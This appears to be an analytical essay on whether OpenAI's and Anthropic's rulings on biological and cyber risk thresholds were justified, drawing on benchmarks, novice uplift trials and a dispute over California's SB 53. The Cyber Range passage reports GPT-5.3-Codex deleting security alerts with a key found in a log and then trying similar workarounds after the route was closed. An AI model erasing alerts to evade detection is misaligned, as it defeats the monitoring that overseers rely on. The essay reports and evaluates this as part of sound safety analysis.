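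Righetti also pointed out that OpenAI had tested the model alone, while the threshold concerns a person working with a model. On an earlier set of long written questions about biological threats, novices had scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o's help. OpenAI later reported that GPT-4o alone scored about zero, although the company may have changed the questions or the marking in between. Righetti concluded that he couldn't tell whether o1-preview had reached the High threshold, and he didn't know whether OpenAI could tell either.

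Figures that OpenAI published in April 2025 partly support Righetti. On the tacit knowledge test, a scientist at the 80th percentile of the PhD-level experts scored 63%, and the experts' consensus answers scored 80%. Righetti had suspected that o1-preview's score of 69% might already match expert performance, and the model did beat most individual experts. But OpenAI had also rewritten 108 ProtocolQA questions so that the model had to write an answer instead of choosing one. On these, 19 scientists with PhDs had a median score of 42%, and only one of the models that OpenAI compared, a version of the newer o3, did better. The multiple-choice format had probably made o1-preview look more capable than it was. These results support Righetti's claim that OpenAI had not shown that its ruling was right, but they don't show that it was wrong.

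Some outsiders thought the concern was premature. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024) reviewed the available studies and found no sign of an immediate biological risk from the models of the time. A large international panel chaired by Bengio was more concerned. It wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) that rapid gains on tests were making large-scale risks "increasingly hard to rule out" in near-future models. At the end of that month, OpenAI rated o3-mini Medium for CBRN weapons, the same as o1.

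### o3 and the Virology Capabilities Test

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025, under the new version of its framework. Its Safety Advisory Group ruled that neither model reached High in any category. For biology, OpenAI gave almost the same reasons as it had for o1, but added that several tests put its models "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. It expected models to cross the threshold soon.

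It is unclear from the published scores why OpenAI placed o3 below the High threshold. In versions trained not to refuse, both models scored above 20% on written questions about each of the five stages of making a biological threat, though OpenAI noted that this test was nearing the limit of its usefulness. On 350 virology questions from SecureBio, every model beat the human average of 40%. That included GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated Low, so the test could not show where the High threshold lay.

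In *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, Mowshowitz also called o3 "on the cusp of having dangerous capabilities", which was close to OpenAI's own assessment.

The following week, researchers from SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC published the Virology Capabilities Test. They looked for questions that a web search would not answer, including some that depend on interpreting an image or on advice that experienced colleagues pass on in person. A typical question describes a failed attempt to grow a certain virus in a certain type of cell, gives the conditions and duration, and asks for the most likely problem. eWeek reported that the first version had 322 questions.

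Virologists with PhD-level training averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%, as Andrew Chow reported in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, who co-wrote the study, told him that people who tried to make biological weapons had often failed because they lacked access to the right expertise. Researchers already knew that models were strong on academic facts, but not whether they could also give detailed practical help. OpenAI had relied on that uncertainty when it rated o1 below High.

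Donoughe said only that the results made him "a little nervous", and neither he nor his colleague Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told Chow that o3 was over OpenAI's threshold. Hendrycks wanted companies to limit unfiltered models to trusted users, and said it would be reckless not to have good safeguards within six months. OpenAI replied that it already had safeguards, and that it had flagged and blocked 98.7% of the unsafe conversations during a thousand hours of attempts to get dangerous biological material out of the new models. It had added those protections even though its below-High rating did not require them.

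Much weaker models also beat the virologists, which makes the comparison less alarming. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.9%. If beating the average specialist on this test meant crossing the biology threshold, Claude had crossed it before o1 existed, and hardly anyone believed that at the time. A high score shows that a model can often identify a problem from a written description, but not whether a beginner could describe the problem properly or carry out the repair. Developers who still use the test, which now has 279 questions, interpret it in this narrower way. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, presents it as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish.

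### Anthropic moves first

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, a month after the virology results. The company explained this precautionary decision at greater length in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), citing its models' progress on biology tests. Within a year, Claude had gone from below the expert score on the Virology Capabilities Test to comfortably above it.

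Anthropic had also run trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants who used Claude 4 models, and Opus 4 in particular, scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors.

The group using Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet-only group. Anthropic had set a fivefold improvement as the sign of serious risk, but it activated the safeguards anyway. Epoch AI found the fivefold mark confusing. The internet-only group had scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would be 125%, which is impossible on an ordinary percentage scale. Anthropic's decision therefore depended much more on judgment than on a test score.

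### The quarrel over tacit knowledge

On 12 June 2025, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND, an American research organisation, published the most direct challenge to the rulings, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*. They claimed that developers were underestimating the danger from models that had been public since 2024. They mainly blamed the developers' assumption that making a weapon requires tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people gain through hands-on experience and cannot easily put into words. On that assumption, a novice will fail however good a chatbot's advice is, because the chatbot can't supply those skills.

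Brent and McKelvey rejected this assumption on two grounds. People without formal expertise have sometimes managed difficult technical work, and their main example is a Norwegian extremist who synthesised explosives in 2011. Scientists have also written down how to construct pathogens, which suggests that text can convey much of the procedure. They then listed what a weapons project needs, from getting materials to performing technical steps, and argued that a language model can describe all of it.

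To test this, they asked Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for help with recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA that anyone could buy, and judged that all three gave accurate guidance. The final version, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which RAND published on 31 December 2025, concluded more firmly that models were "already capable of guiding motivated users to develop biological weapons."

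The critics' attack on tacit knowledge exposes a confusion, because people use the term for two different things. Anthropic gives an example of each: the subtle visual signs that a reaction is ready, and parts of a procedure that nobody has written down. A model can pass on an unwritten step once it has learned it, but recognising a visual sign may take practice that no text can replace. Models did well on OpenAI's tacit knowledge test, but it is multiple-choice and can measure only what people can put into words. When OpenAI ruled o1 below High, the barrier it relied on was hands-on skill, which the test could not measure. Anthropic also had doubts about that barrier after a very small laboratory pilot in which beginners did surprisingly well even without Claude.

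The claim about the 2024 models is harder to accept. We can infer little from one extremist's success about how many others tried and failed, and making explosives takes different skills from growing viruses. The conversations show that people could get accurate instructions if they could recognise them as accurate, which a novice often can't. Accurate answers alone therefore don't put a model over OpenAI's threshold.

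### ChatGPT agent and Claude Opus 4.5

A month before OpenAI made its precautionary High ruling on ChatGPT agent, Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported the company's warning that such a ruling was coming. The agent could use a web browser and other tools. OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, that this one was slightly better, and that a series of seemingly minor steps can add up to a crossing.

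The ruling brought stricter controls. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, OpenAI sorts biological requests by colour. OpenAI blocks red requests, which ask for help with weapons work that has no legitimate purpose. Yellow requests, which could serve science or harm, usually get a general answer. Green requests ask for basic explanations and are answered without restriction.

Anthropic's firmer wording for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which had divided the Manifold traders, showed that the company was more confident the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, but it was not a finding about what the model could do.

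### Were the later models really different?

OpenAI ruled o3 below the biological threshold and ChatGPT agent, released three months later, above it. Because the gap was so short, OpenAI would have a weak reply to its critics if it said that the later model was more capable.

On SecureBio's virology questions, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models, even with web access and its refusals removed. It had the best score on the rewritten ProtocolQA questions but still scored below the experts' median of 42%. (OpenAI first reported 43% for o3, then lowered the figure after further work to remove answers the model could have looked up.) Like o3, ChatGPT agent fell below the 80% consensus score on the tacit knowledge test.

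Eight SecureBio staff members tested ChatGPT agent separately and rated it at roughly o3's level on tasks where searching many sources gave little advantage. They gave it 15 questions from the Virology Capabilities Test that o3 usually got wrong, and it failed those too. But on ten very hard biology questions that depended on finding the right publications, it got four right, while o3 had averaged 1.5. SecureBio thought this skill at searching gave the agent some new capabilities that would be particularly useful to someone with bad intentions.

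The agent was more capable, but the improvement was narrow, and part of the evidence is a difference of two or three questions. Seven outside experts who tried the agent for OpenAI thought it would mostly help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills, and the model still made mistakes that could make a partly trained person waste months of work and thousands of dollars. This also counts against Brent and McKelvey's conclusion, because they tested older, weaker models.

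OpenAI's published tests give little reason to think that it could have ruled out High for o3 in April if it could not do so for ChatGPT agent in July. This doesn't prove that o3 was over the threshold, since both models may have been under it, but it does suggest that OpenAI changed its ruling at least partly because it had become less willing to accept doubt. OpenAI could answer that when capability rises gradually, any line will separate two models that are nearly alike, and that it had said in April how close the line was. This is a fair defence of the July ruling, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI drew the line just above o3.

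The reply is much better for o1-preview, which came out ten months before ChatGPT agent. Models improved a good deal in that time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone rose from 26.9% to 33.6% on the Virology Capabilities Test between its June and October 2024 versions. ChatGPT agent's crossing in July 2025 is therefore almost no evidence about whether o1-preview had crossed the threshold. Righetti's criticism doesn't depend on that evidence, because he objected to what OpenAI had published in 2024.

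Anthropic can also cite a large improvement between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4. But it measured part of that improvement with the kind of test that Brent and McKelvey consider inadequate, so they have no reason to accept its earlier reassurance about Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They and Anthropic disagree about whether any written test can rule out a capability.

### Delays and verdicts

The delays below run from each outside claim to the first developer ruling that could match it. That ruling is OpenAI's High ruling of 17 July 2025 for claims about OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's decision of 22 May 2025 for claims about models in general.

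| Claim | Date | Delay until the ruling | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders: OpenAI may miss dangerous capabilities in future models | 17 September 2024 | No matching ruling | Cannot be decided |
| Righetti, on Planned Obsolescence: the tests do not show that o1-preview is below High | October 2024 | About 9 months | Borne out, as a complaint about evidence |
| *International AI Safety Report*: large-scale risks are becoming hard to rule out in near-future models | January 2025 | About 4 months | Borne out |
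| Mowshowitz: o3 is on the cusp of dangerous capabilities | April 2025 | About 3 months | Borne out |
| Brent and McKelvey: models from 2024 can already guide users through weapons work | 12 June 2025 | Anthropic 21 days earlier, OpenAI 35 days later | Cannot be decided |

Two of the successes deserve only modest credit. The international panel named no company, threshold or date, and OpenAI had given the same assessment of o3 as Mowshowitz when it released the model. Hendrycks's six-month limit isn't in the table because it was a recommendation to companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both raised their safeguards within three months.

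Righetti's complaint is valid because, when OpenAI made its decision, it had not published an expert score for one of its three tests or any laboratory results.

Brent and McKelvey made the boldest claim, and their gap with the developers was wider than the date of their paper suggests. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, 14 months before its first High ruling in biology, and Anthropic released the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that they tested seven months before it applied ASL-3. If Brent and McKelvey were right, OpenAI was at least 14 months late and Anthropic at least seven. The later rulings can't settle this, because both were precautionary and concerned stronger models. They also don't show that the claim was early, because neither company had found that any of its models was actually over the threshold. Settling the question would require observing novices as they try the laboratory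 work with and without a model's help.

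## Have laboratory studies borne out the biological rulings?

Before anyone had run a large laboratory study of novices, two Epoch AI researchers reviewed what eight AI companies had disclosed about the biological tests behind their rulings. Their paper, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), was published a day after Brent and McKelvey's. Ho and Berg found no strong evidence that a model could help an amateur make a weapon, but still thought Anthropic had been largely justified in activating ASL-3.

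### What the companies' tests measured

About 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's were question sets that a computer could mark. Ho and Berg considered the Virology Capabilities Test the most informative because of its practical focus. They thought less of ProtocolQA, which OpenAI had used to test o1-preview, because the errors in its procedures are artificial and anyone following a procedure could look up the correct version.

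Models had caught up with experts on nearly all the public tests, but Ho and Berg argued that this result was hard to interpret. A low score is reassuring, but a high score could mean either that the model is dangerous or that the test leaves out what makes the work difficult. The tests mostly left out physical skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory.

Ho and Berg could say little about the remaining tests because the companies had published few details. Anthropic described ten biological tests for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI described four for o3 and o4-mini. As far as Ho and Berg knew, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk.

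Sceptics had already asked for better experiments in December 2024, when *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* called for tests with proper controls and realistic conditions. SecureBio, which makes several of the question sets, agreed in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* that studies of people doing biological tasks would be the strongest evidence. But it also defended question sets as a useful, lower level of evidence.

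### 153 novices in a laboratory

Earlier laboratory studies had ten participants or fewer. Anthropic's 2024 pilot had eight, and Anthropic saw no sign that Claude helped them. The first large trial began on 26 June 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a group called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a working biology laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Luca Righetti, one of the paper's two senior authors, had criticised OpenAI's ruling on o1-preview. Anthropic helped pay for the study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but the funders had no authority over the trial's design.

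The organisers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Nobody had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and about four-fifths were undergraduates. The models ran without safety classifiers, so refusals were less likely to hide what they could do. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

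The five tasks represented the main stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The AI group did better on other measures, with a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. In cell growing, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion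 rate on 21 of them.

### What size of effect the trial could exclude

So few people finished that comparing four with five is weak evidence by itself. Hong and colleagues therefore also fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, but they chose this analysis after the trial. In the table, a ratio of 1 means AI made no difference and a ratio of 2 means it doubled the success rate.

| Estimate | Ratio of success rates, AI to no AI | 95% interval |
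|---|---|---|
| Completing the three central tasks, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Completing the three central tasks, pooled model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task of this kind, pooled model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

All three intervals include both 1 and 2, so the trial's results are consistent with AI having no effect on people's chances of finishing and with AI doubling them. The results do make a ratio much above 2.6 unlikely. Even at 2.6, about 17% of people would finish with AI, compared with the 6.6% who finished without it.

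The trial was less sensitive than its organisers intended because they had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the completion rate they saw, a rise from 6.6% to about 12% would have produced a significant result only about a third of the time.

Subject experts and superforecasters had also been too optimistic about the novices, predicting that AI would more than double their success rate, from 12% to 27%. They overestimated how much AI would help beginners, whereas experts and superforecasters in the earlier survey had underestimated how soon models would pass the virology test. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement. The 2025 result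 makes a fivefold improvement very unlikely for the models of that summer.

### 57 novices at a computer

A study published in the same month had a far more worrying result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They reported that those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, which somewhat overstates the gain. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times.

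Novices scored 5.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test without AI and 27.7% with it, which is above the specialists' average. The safeguards seem to have done little to stop the AI users, 89.6% of whom gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

The novices did no better with AI on one set of long virology problems, scoring 53.4% with it and 58.2% without. The organisers had given everyone the scientific paper the problems were based on, and they suspect this removed the hardest part, finding the right source. They had also left a required section out of the instructions by mistake, so the result is not very reliable.

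The companies' trials look more like the computer study because they mostly grade written plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists no significant benefit in Anthropic's 2024 trial of Claude 3. For the Claude 4 models of May 2025, it lists scores that were 1.70 times the internet-only group's with Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times with Opus 4. The Opus 4 result preceded the ASL-3 decision.

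The two 2026 studies used many of the same models, so the difference in their results must come mainly from the tasks and the people. A participant can often succeed at a computer task by passing on the model's answer, and models working alone often did better than the novices who were using them. Laboratory work also requires the participant to carry out the model's advice by hand.

Beginners in the laboratory also had to spot and describe their own problems, which the experts who wrote the test questions had already done for the computer group. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and heavier users of the models were no more successful at growing cells. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. During DNA assembly, the models often recommended the wrong materials. The AI group asked for materials sooner than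 the internet group, but asked for the right ones about as often.

Differences in how the studies counted success may also explain part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for each correct answer, while the main laboratory measure required completing three difficult tasks, so a modest benefit at each step could easily have disappeared from the final count. A later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), relies mainly on these two studies to suggest that AI may help substantially more with digital analysis than with physical work.

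Neither study closely resembles a real attempt. Active Site made the work easier by supplying the laboratory and materials and splitting the work into separate tasks. But its participants were paid volunteers who had eight weeks of half-days, while a determined group could take much longer. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by one of the people who ran the trial, says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real-world effect.

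### Trials with newer models

GovAI's author wants a new laboratory trial every six months, because rigorous trials take too long to fit into a company's release schedule. The models have changed since the summer of 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on an updated version of the Virology Capabilities Test, well above o3's score from April 2025.

There is much less evidence from people using late-2026 models. In November 2026, Reflection, the developer of a model called Beam, reported a small trial in which novices planned on paper how to reconstruct a virus. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, one participant's result was an outlier, and Reflection concluded that neither Beam nor Kimi K3, the Chinese model it used for comparison, gave novices material help. That conclusion is stronger than the trial can support, because the trial was designed to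 test whether Beam helped more than Kimi K3, and two models can score alike when both help a great deal. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models.

### Critics, sceptics and the 2025 rulings

Participants in Active Site's study could use o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold in April 2025, and Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had placed under ASL-3 in May.

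The result favours OpenAI on o3. Internet access with AI blocked is a reasonable stand-in for the company's 2021 baseline, and access to o3 and several other models together gave no large advantage over it. But OpenAI has never said how large an advantage counts as "meaningful" help, and the trial did not rule out a doubling. The participants were also less prepared than the novices in OpenAI's definition, since half of them came from outside biology. Participants with more biology experience did not benefit noticeably more from AI when growing cells, but the trial was too small to settle this.

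Anthropic's precautionary ruling also holds up, because the company had said only that it could not rule the capability out, and nine months later the best available experiment had still not ruled out a moderate effect. But Opus 4 could not turn beginners into competent virologists, so anyone who took the activation of ASL-3 to mean that it could was wrong.

The trial counts against Brent and McKelvey's claim that the weaker models of 2024 could already guide motivated users through weapons development. Very few people in either group finished the whole sequence, and plausible advice from a chatbot did not noticeably change that. The trial does support them on one point, because more than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which many experts thought people had to learn from a mentor. Their claim still can't be decided, since their motivated user may be more persistent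 than a paid student, but it looks less likely than it did in 2025.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, which found no sign of immediate danger from the models of 2024, has therefore held up better than the critics' view that models had already crossed the threshold. This does not undermine Righetti's complaint about o1-preview. He had argued that OpenAI needed laboratory evidence, and the laboratory evidence he later helped to collect was mostly reassuring.

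Some critics think the focus on beginners was mistaken. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, argues that AI will make trained biologists dangerous before beginners, because an expert can ask better questions and recognise a bad answer.

### The threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns such experts, and the company became less confident in its rulings on it during 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups produce novel weapons, and put the risk at "low", with substantial uncertainty. By June, Anthropic thought that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still ruled that the model fell short of CB-2, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

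The May revision of CB-2 makes those two statements easier to reconcile. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that significant help to threat actors was no longer enough to cross the threshold. Mythos 5 seems to have met that part of the old wording, but Anthropic's June statement does not settle whether it met the part about the scale of harm. A March forecast that a Claude model would cross the threshold by summer therefore cannot be judged right or wrong.

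Anthropic did not treat the model as safely below the threshold. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that it blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5, the public version of the same model. A LessWrong post, *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, cited this as evidence that the important decisions now fall between CB-1 and CB-2, where the policy gives little guidance. The post proposed warning levels based on which obstacles a model removes.

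The next ruling came on 1 September 2026, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These are the same model with different safeguards, which are stronger on Fable, the public version. Anthropic judged in the card's summary that the model had CB-1 capabilities, but in the detailed section it explained more cautiously that it "conservatively" treats the model as over that threshold. This therefore looks like another precautionary ruling.

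Anthropic ruled the model short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and gave four reasons:

- It rarely produced new ideas and tended to return to the same design however people prompted it.
- It had poor strategic judgment. It accepted the user's framing, offered optimistic plans and overlooked how errors build up over a long project.
- It sometimes misreported what published studies had found, in ways that only a specialist would catch.
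- It gave guesses as firm figures and drew up plans that ignored limits on space and staff.

The biology experts who tried to develop attack scenarios with the model gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, which indicates that it saved them meaningful time. Nobody gave it a 4, the score for help comparable to a world-leading expert's. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0.

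The same document also contains contrary evidence from a 16-hour exercise in which five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, planned a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic accepted that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. This is close to what CB-2 describes, although the specialists were not among the few hundred leading people whom the threshold concerns, and the exercise did not involve planning a weapon.

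Anthropic also acknowledged that the experts had mostly used an earlier version of the model with its refusals removed, and it suspected that this version was somewhat worse at scientific judgment than the final one. If so, the tests overstated the weaknesses that kept the final model below the threshold.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, another LessWrong post, agreed that the model was probably below CB-2 but objected that the decision may have rested on fewer than ten experts, only three of them in chemistry. It also suggested that one automated test, a task in designing biological sequences, had allowed the model too little text. People had two to three hours of skilled labour, at perhaps $150 to $250 an hour, while the model's text allowance cost about $50. Mythos 5.1 still matched the best human candidates, so a larger allowance might have raised its score.

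The reviewers' most serious complaint was that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities, although it had given outsiders a version to test for other risks. OpenAI did let SecureBio test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release that autumn. But SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* warns that access varies between developers, who often decide what the testers may examine. A laboratory trial with experts would be a better check on CB-2 than more expert interviews. GovAI's author expects such trials to be substantially harder to design than the novice trial, and wants researchers to start piloting them now.

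## Was OpenAI right that its first "High" cyber model lacked long-range autonomy?

In February 2026, OpenAI and a watchdog group disagreed about how far one model could get in a cyberattack without a human directing it. The disputes over biology were about what a novice could do with a model's help, but in cybersecurity a model can carry out the attack itself.

The model was GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. It was the first model that the company treated as High in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI had forecast the crossing the previous November in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* system card. The classification was precautionary, and OpenAI stated that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful and called the model the first to hit High, as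 Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

### The tests behind the ruling

OpenAI had looked at past cyber incidents that did severe harm and concluded that the attackers needed to find advanced flaws that were useful in practice, automate an attack from start to finish, and work consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. It has a test for each of these three skills and considers strong results on all of them necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests.

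| Test | What the model must do | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional hacking contests | Find and exploit flaws, as in Cybench | About the same as its successor | No clear change |
| CVE-Bench | Break into web applications with known real-world flaws, without a description of the flaw or the source code | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range | Carry out a whole attack on a simulated network | 53% | 80% |

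GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, which OpenAI measures with CVE-Bench. The improvement there was only three percentage points, or about three attempts out of 102, since OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each.

The large improvement was on Cyber Range, where GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 scenarios. In one, it had to notice that a server was running an altered program, find a copy, work out how the program functioned and attack the server. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI gave them the exact memory addresses. In another scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alerts, found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts and finished the task. OpenAI had left that route open by mistake. After the company closed it, the model kept trying similar workarounds.

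These results are less impressive than they sound, because a model passes a scenario if it succeeds once in 16 attempts, and the simulated networks have no defenders watching for an intruder. Irregular, a security company, also tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI. The model succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks, up from 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but another version of GPT-5.2 had managed 100%. GPT-5.3-Codex failed every challenge in a harder set, which requires a model to plan and carry out attacks in several stages under realistic constraints. With results this mixed, OpenAI had good reason to call its ruling a precaution.

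### The complaint and the reply

Within days, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking a new California law, SB 53. The law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and forbids misleading statements about whether they have done so. Developers can still choose most of what they promise in these frameworks.

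As Nolan reported it, the group's argument ran as follows:

1. OpenAI had classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity.
2. For such models, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding abilities.
3. OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before deploying the model.
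4. OpenAI had therefore failed to follow its own framework, which SB 53 prohibits.

The group also made two fallback arguments. It said OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor already led the benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also said that if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

In the system card, OpenAI had already answered the main argument. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to carry out a long operation without human direction. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability on substitute tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory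 Group, had confirmed the result. The company said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

OpenAI could be right about whether the model had long-range autonomy and wrong about whether the framework required the safeguards, or the reverse, because the first depends on the model's abilities and the second on the framework's text.

### What the framework required

The framework does use the words "in conjunction with", in the table row on High cyber capability. The column on risks lists ordinary attacks by criminals and a second danger, that a model able to get around sandboxes and monitoring might, in conjunction with long-range autonomy, leave OpenAI unable to track any other risk. The next column, on safeguards, requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and attaches no condition about autonomy.

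OpenAI reads the condition in the first column as applying to the second too. This is possible, because the safeguards exist to reduce the risks listed beside them. It also fits the company's general procedure, which is to identify plausible routes to harm and then pick safeguards for each one. Under that procedure, a route that requires an ability the model lacks needs no safeguards.

The framework's entry on long-range autonomy is unclear about which models need a report on misalignment safeguards. It calls for one "if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories", which, read alone, covers every High model. But the sentence appears as a potential response to long-range autonomy, so OpenAI could have meant only High or Critical models that also have long-range autonomy.

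An appendix on how to show that the safeguards are good enough is harder for OpenAI to explain. It gives five claims that the company could make, and the first is that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously. The evidence would be tests of long-range autonomy showing that the model can't act alone in the way OpenAI fears. On this scheme, OpenAI would still have to write a safeguards report for the Safety Advisory Group to review, and would argue there that the model lacks autonomy. Cyber is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, as the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had observed months before the dispute. The first claim would therefore have almost no use if models without autonomy were exempt from the start.

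The Midas Project's reading therefore fits the text better, although the appendix is only illustrative and OpenAI's reading is not absurd. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, went further and wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI's own note was about deployments that it classifies as High, which included GPT-5.3-Codex. This weakens another argument OpenAI might have made, that a precautionary classification triggers no requirements because nobody had shown that the model reached High.

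The cyber row complicates the complaint because it ties these safeguards to large-scale use inside OpenAI, so releasing the model to the public would not have triggered them. OpenAI was using the model internally and had a system that reviewed all internal Codex sessions run with its standard tools. But the company acknowledged that this system, which checks activity only afterwards, would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal use. To satisfy the stricter reading, OpenAI would probably have had to rely on the claim that the model lacked autonomy.

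### What the model could do

OpenAI had no good test of whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. It wrote in the system card that it had no robust evaluations or firm threshold for this and was relying on substitutes. It named one, Terminal-Bench, in which a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on version 2.0, compared with about 65% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Biggish's *OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex tops benchmarks, claims it helped build itself*. Without a threshold, such a score can't show whether a model has long-range autonomy.

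OpenAI also applied different burdens of proof to two very similar abilities. A model can reach High by automating whole cyber operations. Long-range autonomy is the ability to act for long enough without human direction to realise a High-level threat, "e.g., a cyberattack". OpenAI assumed that the model could automate whole operations because it could not rule this out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had not seen that ability demonstrated. The two definitions are not identical, since long-range autonomy includes deceiving people where an attack depends on it. But it is hard to see how OpenAI could be confident that the model lacked one ability when it could not rule out the other.

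Some evidence in the system card counts against OpenAI's position:

- On Cyber Range, GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI saw reliably control a remote machine over an unstable connection. OpenAI thought the results as a whole suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours and at least 50 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes).
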